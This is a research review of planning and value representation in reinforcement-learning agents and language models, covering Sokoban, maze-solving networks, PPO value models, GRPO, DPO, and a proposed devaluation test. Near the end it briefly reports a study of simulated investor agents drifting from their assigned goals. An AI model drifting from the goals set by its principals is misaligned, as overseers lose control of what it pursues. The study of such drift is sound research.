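A frozen policy can adapt by tracking recent rewards, or by working out the consequences of actions before taking them. The most detailed evidence for the second comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with an actor-critic method and gave it no model of the game. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and its activity forms a grid that lines up with the board. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. It also behaved in ways that suggest planning. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start of harder levels improved its results by about 5%, although it received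 no new information about the board in that time. When it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

Complicated learned rules might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether and in which direction the agent would later push a box off it, and another predicted whether and from which direction the agent would step onto it. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, these routes came to match its later moves more closely.

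They then altered the agent's routes in levels they had designed with a short way and a long way to the goal. The agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern of activity that the probe associated with "never" at the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison.

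| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the box's route in the first layer are only modest evidence, because random patterns often worked too and their success varied widely from one set to another. The results in the third layer are much clearer.

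Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on hard levels that they had not designed for the purpose. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's actions to match in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The agent tended to resist edits that would have left a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. It sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so than at other times.

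### Whether the plans contain values

An agent can have a plan without estimating how much reward the plan will bring. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such an estimate in a network and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose among plans by comparing their predicted values.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found instead that they could read the plan directly from 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a grid of activity covering the board. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels.

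The network builds its plan in stages. Boxes and targets first produce positive activity in the squares next to them, in channels that each represent a direction of movement. The network's connections then extend these short segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

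Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this activity resembles Q, because it is high for moves that lead to a target, low for moves that fail, and determines which move wins. But they also point out that, unlike Q, it does not reflect the penalty for each step. In their version of the game the penalty is 0.1, so a route that is ten steps longer earns 1 less, which is as much as the reward for putting a box on a target. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

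The activity therefore seems to record whether a route works, not how much reward it will bring. That would explain why the 2024 probe found no value for each plan, even though the network chooses between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, the critic's estimate depends on the plan, and the actor can form a plan without that estimate.

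Devaluing a target would probably have no effect on this agent. The target would look the same as before, so the agent would form the same plan and push a box onto it. In the standard game this would be the right choice, because each box on a target earns 1, but finishing the level earns 10 and requires a box on every target. A fair test would need more targets than boxes, a visible mark on the worthless target, and training on levels where such marks mattered. The agent could then pass by not starting any route from a marked target, which requires only a yes-or-no signal, not an estimate of each target's value. Targets worth 1, 2 and 3 would be a harder test.

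The agent is much better equipped to handle a change in what its actions lead to, because that change is visible on the board. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent forming plans in levels where walls appear and disappear. A frozen policy can therefore adapt its route but not respond at all to a change in the destination's value.

### The cheese in the maze

Plans in Sokoban depend on where the targets are. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found an even simpler representation of a goal's location. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. The cheese gave a reward of 10 and was always in the top-right five-by-five region. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image.

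When the cheese was not in the top right, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. In mazes where the two routes split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to reach cheese that was only a few steps away, as expected if it were weighing reward against delay. But straight-line distance also seemed to matter, even after accounting for the number of steps. That distance doesn't affect how soon the reward arrives, so the sight of nearby cheese may simply trigger the approach.

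About halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced this activity with activity from a different maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, also often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At these averages, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively, although it could recover from mistakes. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so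 other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Another edit looks more like devaluation because it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. The researchers recorded the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted this difference as the network ran. But in most of the mazes they examined closely, the network behaved as if the cheese were hidden, whereas a rat whose food has been devalued can still see the food but no longer wants it.

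Two further results suggest that the pattern represents the cheese's location rather than its worth. Subtracting the pattern worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a signal for worth should apply wherever the cheese is. Adding the pattern did not make the network more likely to seek the cheese, although adding a signal for worth should have done so unless the attraction was already at its maximum.

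Cutting the reward for cheese from 10 to 0 would not change the image the network sees, so it would take the same path. To pass a devaluation test, the network would need training on cheese of varying worth and a visible sign of the cheese's current worth, such as its colour.

### Separating location from worth

The Sokoban and maze networks had little need to represent how much a goal was worth, because every target and every piece of cheese earned the same reward throughout training. An agent can do well in such a task by finding the goal and going there.

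A better experiment would put two pieces of cheese in each maze, each coloured to show its current worth, and vary both colours and positions during training. Suppose the pieces are worth 10 and 4 and are equally far away. Changing the activity that represents location should change where the agent goes, perhaps to an empty square. Swapping the activity that represents worth should make the agent choose the other piece, and the same swap should work wherever the pieces are. Raising both worths equally should not change the choice, because only their difference matters when the distances are equal.

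The network with shuffled rewards is the most promising candidate for this experiment because the worth of each situation varied independently of its place on the map. The network's behaviour already shows that it can use current worth, and editing its activity could show where and how it encodes that information.

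## Language models deployed without their value models

Language models are the most widely used policies trained by reinforcement learning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, each possible next token is an action, and the model's probabilities for those tokens are its policy. Unlike the Sokoban and maze networks, a language model learns a great deal from predicting human-written text before it receives any reward. Anyone looking for traces of a critic has to separate them from what the model learned in that earlier training.

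### How PPO trains a language model

PPO trains a language model alongside a value model, the usual name for a critic that reads unfinished text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, set out the procedure. The policy model writes an answer, and a reward function, often another network trained on human judgements, scores the answer once it is complete. After every token, the value model estimates how much reward is still to come. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for departing from it. The charge for each token is:

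$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy now gives a token a probability of 60%, where the reference model gave it 20%. The penalty is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11. If the value model assigns the text a value of 0.5 before the token and 0.7 after it, and γ is 1, the prediction error is −0.11 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.09. Because the error is positive, the token becomes even more probable, before the reward function has scored anything.

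Liu and colleagues report that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy. Outsiders usually can't use the value model, because its trainers did not save it or did not release it. One reason to drop the value model is its size. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that the critic is comparable in size to the policy.

### Searching with the value model

Liu and colleagues kept the value model and used it to guide a search during writing. Before choosing each token, their program runs a number of simulations, 50 in the sentiment task below. Each simulation starts from the text so far and follows a path through possible continuations, at each point taking the token with the highest value of:

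$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

N counts earlier visits and *c* is a constant. The formula favours tokens that have led to high estimates, have high probability under the policy, or have seldom been tried in the search. When the path reaches a new piece of text, the value model scores it, and the program uses the score to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program picks a token according to how often the search visited it.

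In one example, the task was to continue the gloomy opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive way. The policy's most likely next word was "bad". With the search, the most likely next word was "person", which allowed a positive ending.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks: writing with a chosen sentiment, avoiding toxic text, stating facts that help another model answer questions, and replying as a helpful and harmless chatbot. They compared it with sampling directly from the same policy. In the first two tasks, they also sampled 50 or 20 complete texts and used the value model to pick the best.

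| Task and measure | Policy alone | Best of 50 or 20 samples | Policy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with the requested positive sentiment | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Texts with the requested negative sentiment | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Average maximum toxicity (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Questions answered correctly with the stated facts | 58.7% | Not reported | 59.1% |
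| Reward model's score for chatbot replies | 1.72 | Not reported | 1.75 |

The gains were large for sentiment and toxicity and very small for the other two tasks. Human raters judged that the search produced the requested sentiment more often than the policy alone did, but that its text was on topic less often.

The value model's benefit depended heavily on how the program used it. Picking the best of 50 finished texts barely improved sentiment. Ranking the policy's most likely tokens by value at each step, without a search, did much worse than the full method, and in the chatbot task it cut the average score from 1.72 to 0.89. The value model's estimates for single tokens were probably too rough to follow directly, and useful only when the search combined many of them with the policy's proposals.

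Search alone does not explain the gains either. When Liu and colleagues replaced the value model with the reward model, which normally scores only complete text, fewer texts had the requested sentiment, and the chatbot score fell to 1.70. Even after PPO training for about four times as long, the policy alone did worse than the search. So the value model had learned something about unfinished text that the policy was not using.

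Using that knowledge takes a lot of computation. By a simple estimate, a search with 50 simulations makes writing 100 times slower, because each simulation runs both models. Reusing parts of the search from one token to the next reduces the slowdown. The best-of-50 comparison also used far more computation than a single sample but gained nothing on sentiment, so extra computation alone was not enough.

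### Training without a critic

Many language models never had a value model to lose. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give the advantage it assigns to answer *i*, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

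Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A mistaken step in an answer that still turns out right therefore becomes more probable, although over many samples such steps should more often precede wrong answers.

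The group's mean takes the place of V(s) for the prompt, but the algorithm discards it after the update and never estimates the value of a partial answer. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the scale of the advantages. If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, a gap of 2 instead of 2.31, although the reward for a right answer is 1 more than for a wrong one in both cases. Rewards recovered from a model trained this way would therefore vary in scale from prompt to prompt.

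Asadulaev and colleagues argue that training without a critic still involves value. They start from an idealised model in which every step, including the choice of token, is a smooth function. The algorithm that computes the updates works backwards through the answer, calculating how a small change in each situation would have changed the later reward. On average, the result equals the slope of V(s). Real models pick discrete tokens, which blocks one route for this calculation, but the model's attention to earlier text provides another. The remaining error is small when the model is nearly certain of each token.

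Even if the approximation is good, the signal exists only during training, like the values in Fox and Loewenstein's argument, so the finished policy may not retain it. The slope of V(s) also indicates which changes would help, but not how much reward to expect.

Both kinds of training were in use in 2025 and 2026. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) described PPO as still widely used and as the standard algorithm for training on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) called GRPO the most popular method for reasoning tasks and attributed this to the success of the DeepSeek-R1 model. *CRAFT* also treated GRPO as the default for reasoning. These are passing remarks in research papers, not surveys of practice at large AI companies, and they don't show whether learned critics are returning.

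Brown and colleagues' own method keeps a learned value estimate. They train a model's action values directly, as in Q-learning, but build each action value from the policy's probabilities plus the output of a value head. They prove that this produces the same sequence of policies and state values as a modified version of PPO. After the value head is deleted, it is therefore impossible to tell from the remaining policy whether its trainers thought of it as an actor or as a Q-learner.

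### Advantages stored between two models

The penalty for leaving the reference model makes it possible to calculate what a fully trained policy stores. In the earlier example, the token raised the value estimate by 0.2 and cost 0.11, so training kept pushing its probability up. As the probability rises, so does the charge. Training settles only when the two balance and the prediction error is zero for every token:

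$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The right side is the advantage, with the reward *r* counted before the penalty. This is the entropy result with the reference model in place of a policy that gives all actions equal probability. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives it for language models. When only the last token earns a score, the advantage of any earlier token is how much it changed the expected result.

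A token whose probability rose from 20% to 60% in training therefore has an advantage of about 0.11 when β is 0.1. The table lists two alternatives.

| Next token | Reference model | Trained policy | Advantage (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 20% | 60% | +0.11 |
| "Perhaps" | 1% | 5% | +0.16 |
| "No" | 79% | 35% | −0.08 |

Someone who had only the trained policy would see that it writes "No" seven times as often as "Perhaps", and might conclude that "No" had earned more reward. In fact "Perhaps" has the highest advantage of the three. (These advantages average about 0.05 under the policy instead of zero, because V(s) includes the penalty for the present token and the reward on the right side does not.)

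Rearranging the formula separates two influences on the policy:

$$\log \pi(a|s) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s) + \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}$$

The first term comes from copying text, much as a repetition learner copies choices, and the second comes from reward. The policy's probabilities contain only their sum. Recovering the advantages requires β and the reference model, which developers don't normally run after training.

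Sometimes a tuned model and its untuned version are both public. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, used the log-ratios between two such models' token probabilities to guide a third, larger model, which required running all three for every token. They also trained a separate value function, which worked better than the log-ratios for comparing longer pieces of text but worse for adjusting single tokens. Using both raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on an instruction-following test from 19.5% to 26.5%. The log-ratios therefore held usable information about value, but did not fully replace an explicit estimate.

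Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one method designed around this formula. It takes pairs of answers and adjusts the policy until the total of β log(π/π_ref) tends to be higher for the preferred answer, with no critic and no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a model trained with DPO also learned which tokens mattered. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job title. The log-ratios stood out at the wrong tokens, although training had compared only whole answers. This illustration used a few examples and did not measure accuracy.

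In another test, Rafailov and colleagues searched for likely sequences using only the trained policy's probabilities. The share of summaries that beat a human-preferred one rose by 10 to 15 percentage points when the search kept five candidate sequences instead of one. Keeping more than five made the summaries longer and worse. Search can evidently improve a policy's output without a value model.

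The formula also helps interpret the experiment by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, whose search counts the same penalty as PPO does. If the policy were optimal, each token's gain would exactly equal its penalty, so a search using an accurate value model would rate all tokens equally and provide no grounds for overriding the policy. The large gains in sentiment suggest that the policy was far from optimal, though the researchers had to approximate the calculation in some set-ups. Advantages read from such a policy would be approximate at best.

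### Whether every language model contains action values

Some researchers claim much more broadly that the logits of any language model are action values. Rafailov and colleagues note that every language model is the best possible policy for some reward function. Two papers extend the idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without receiving a reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, conclude that the logits equal the action values of a reward the model has implicitly learned, plus an unknown number for each situation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, call the logits an "implicit Q-function".

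The mathematics is correct but guarantees very little, because one can always construct a suitable reward afterwards. Take any policy π and define the reward for each token as log π(a|s), with an entropy bonus of strength 1. A different policy, *p*, would then earn on average:

$$\sum_a p(a|s)\big[\log \pi(a|s) - \log p(a|s)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi)$$

This is zero if *p* equals π and negative otherwise, so π is optimal. The argument applies equally to an untrained model with random weights. It would also imply that a model trained on wrong answers has high action values for wrong answers.

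The claim is informative only if someone can specify the reward independently, for example as the reward used in training. PPO with a penalty has such a reward, so the formula makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For supervised fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues treat matching the example answers as the reward, so "high action value" means little more than "likely in the examples".

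Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the logits measure how promising a situation is. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 on four different parts of a dataset, then gave them mathematical solutions divided into steps. After each step, they calculated the state value that the logits would imply if they were action values:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\text{logit}(a)}$$

The four copies ranked the steps almost identically, and their rankings partly agreed with those of two other models. But models with similar training would probably agree about many things, such as how predictable the next word is. A stronger test would be to have a model finish the solution many times from each step and check whether steps with higher figures were followed by correct answers more often.

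State values are the weakest part of the claim because, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, adding the same number to every logit does not change the policy. If a model's logits for two tokens are 2 and 1, the formula gives V(s) = 2.31, and adding 5 to both raises it to 7.31. Next-token training depends only on probabilities, so it never corrects the shift, and the state values implied by a model's initial logits can be wrong by any amount.

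*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows how to constrain state values by adding a term to ordinary next-token training. The term penalises any mismatch between a token's log-probability and the change in state value from one situation to the next. A coefficient λ sets the term's strength, and ordinary training, where λ is 0, leaves the state values unconstrained. In practice, Brown and colleagues can start their policy from an existing language model, but that model doesn't supply a value head, so they have to start one from random weights.

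### Value that a model represents but does not follow

A language model could also compute values in its internal activity, so the logits are not the only place to look. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) searched for such values in two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the model had to cross a five-by-five grid while seeing only the squares next to it. The researchers calculated the length of the shortest route to the goal after each possible move, given what the model had seen so far, and trained a linear probe to predict these lengths from the model's activity.

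The probe usually identified the best move, even when an obstacle made a detour necessary, but the model often chose a different move. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the choice wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, and the choice was right and the probe wrong in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, where Luo and colleagues estimated each option's value by letting the model continue 40 times, these figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%, respectively.

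Changing the model's activity along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on its choices. For the grid, the researchers also compared the model's activity in matched situations where a square was either blocked or free, and learned how the activity changed with the values of the moves. Adding the corresponding change to later layers worked better, shifting the model towards the better move. When a program applied such edits throughout each episode, success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and from 59% to 68% for the largest.

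These edits don't prove that the model chooses by an estimate of value. The pattern learned from blocked and free squares may partly encode whether a square is blocked. The improvement also depended on the probe to select the move to encourage, so the program was in effect a new critic attached to a frozen policy. The values can't be copied from a critic's estimates for these tasks, because the models attempted them without special training.

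As with the Procgen actors, finding information about value in a model's activity doesn't show that the information affects the model's choices. Luo and colleagues also cite a method by Choi and colleagues (2026) that estimates expected reward from the actor's own hidden activity. Such a method could provide a learned critic without a second large model, but the estimate might still not affect the policy's choices.

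### A devaluation test for a language model

An experimenter can tell a language model, but not a rat, that an outcome has lost its value. A good test would separate this from a change that the experimenter doesn't mention to the model.

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model in a text game with two machines. The north machine gives copper coins and the south machine gives silver coins, each worth 1. Each prompt offers a choice between one machine and a rest worth 0.1, and the coin appears only after the choice. No prompt states which machine gives which coin, so the model can learn the connection only in its weights. The developers then freeze the model, and an experimenter makes copper worthless in one of three ways.

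| How copper loses its worth | What the frozen model receives | What its first choice can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in the prompt | "Copper coins are now worthless", with no mention of a machine | Whether it can connect the news with what the north machine gives |
| Experience earlier in the session | A shop refuses copper coins, with neither machine present | Whether it can also work out the new worth for itself |
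| A silent change to the scoring program | Nothing new | Nothing, because it must choose as before |

No coins should appear during the test, as in an extinction test. A model that responds to the news should start resting when offered the north machine but keep using the south machine, which would rule out a general loss of interest. If it does so at the first opportunity, its weights must hold a record of which machine gives copper, which neither a cached value nor an action preference contains. The model might make this choice by writing out its reasoning first, so the experimenter should run the test with and without written reasoning.

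Failure would be harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour. The experimenter should therefore ask the model which machine gives copper and let it choose directly between copper and silver. If it answers correctly, takes the silver and still uses the north machine, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it. That result would be the closest counterpart to the overtrained rat's behaviour and to the mismatch that Luo and colleagues found. Determining whether the habit came from reward or repetition would still require training with forced choices.

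No published study appears to have run an outcome-devaluation test on a language model. *CogBench* (2024) gave language models the two-step task, but that task measures how a model adjusts within a session and doesn't devalue any outcome between training and test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models use the abilities they have to pursue a given goal, and mentions habits only in passing.

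*Technical Report* (2025), which evaluates whether agents drift from their goals, contains the experiment closest to a stated change. Its simulated investors faced a switch between goals such as maximising profit and minimising emissions. When the switch was the only source of pressure, agents that described a drifted goal nearly always described a mixture of the two goals, and their stated goals generally matched their behaviour. This resembles a partial failure to respond to news of a change. But the earlier goal came from instructions in the session rather than from reward in training, so the result has little bearing on what an agent retains from its critic.

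*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a reversal test. A model would explore a maze containing "Gold" and "Mold" while experimenters altered its activity after each choice, in a positive direction for Gold and a negative one for Mold. Once the model had learned to seek Gold, they would swap the directions. The model would experience the new consequences of its choices after the swap, so the test would measure relearning rather than devaluation.

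*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) has the experimental control that a devaluation study would need. It trains small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by an ideal statistical reasoner, so the strength of each model's initial expectations is known exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models abandon a failing action about as often as that reasoner would. The study then measures how training on outcomes changes the same models' tendency to switch. Researchers could add a devalued outcome to this design to tell how much of a model's persistence came from imitation and how much from reward.
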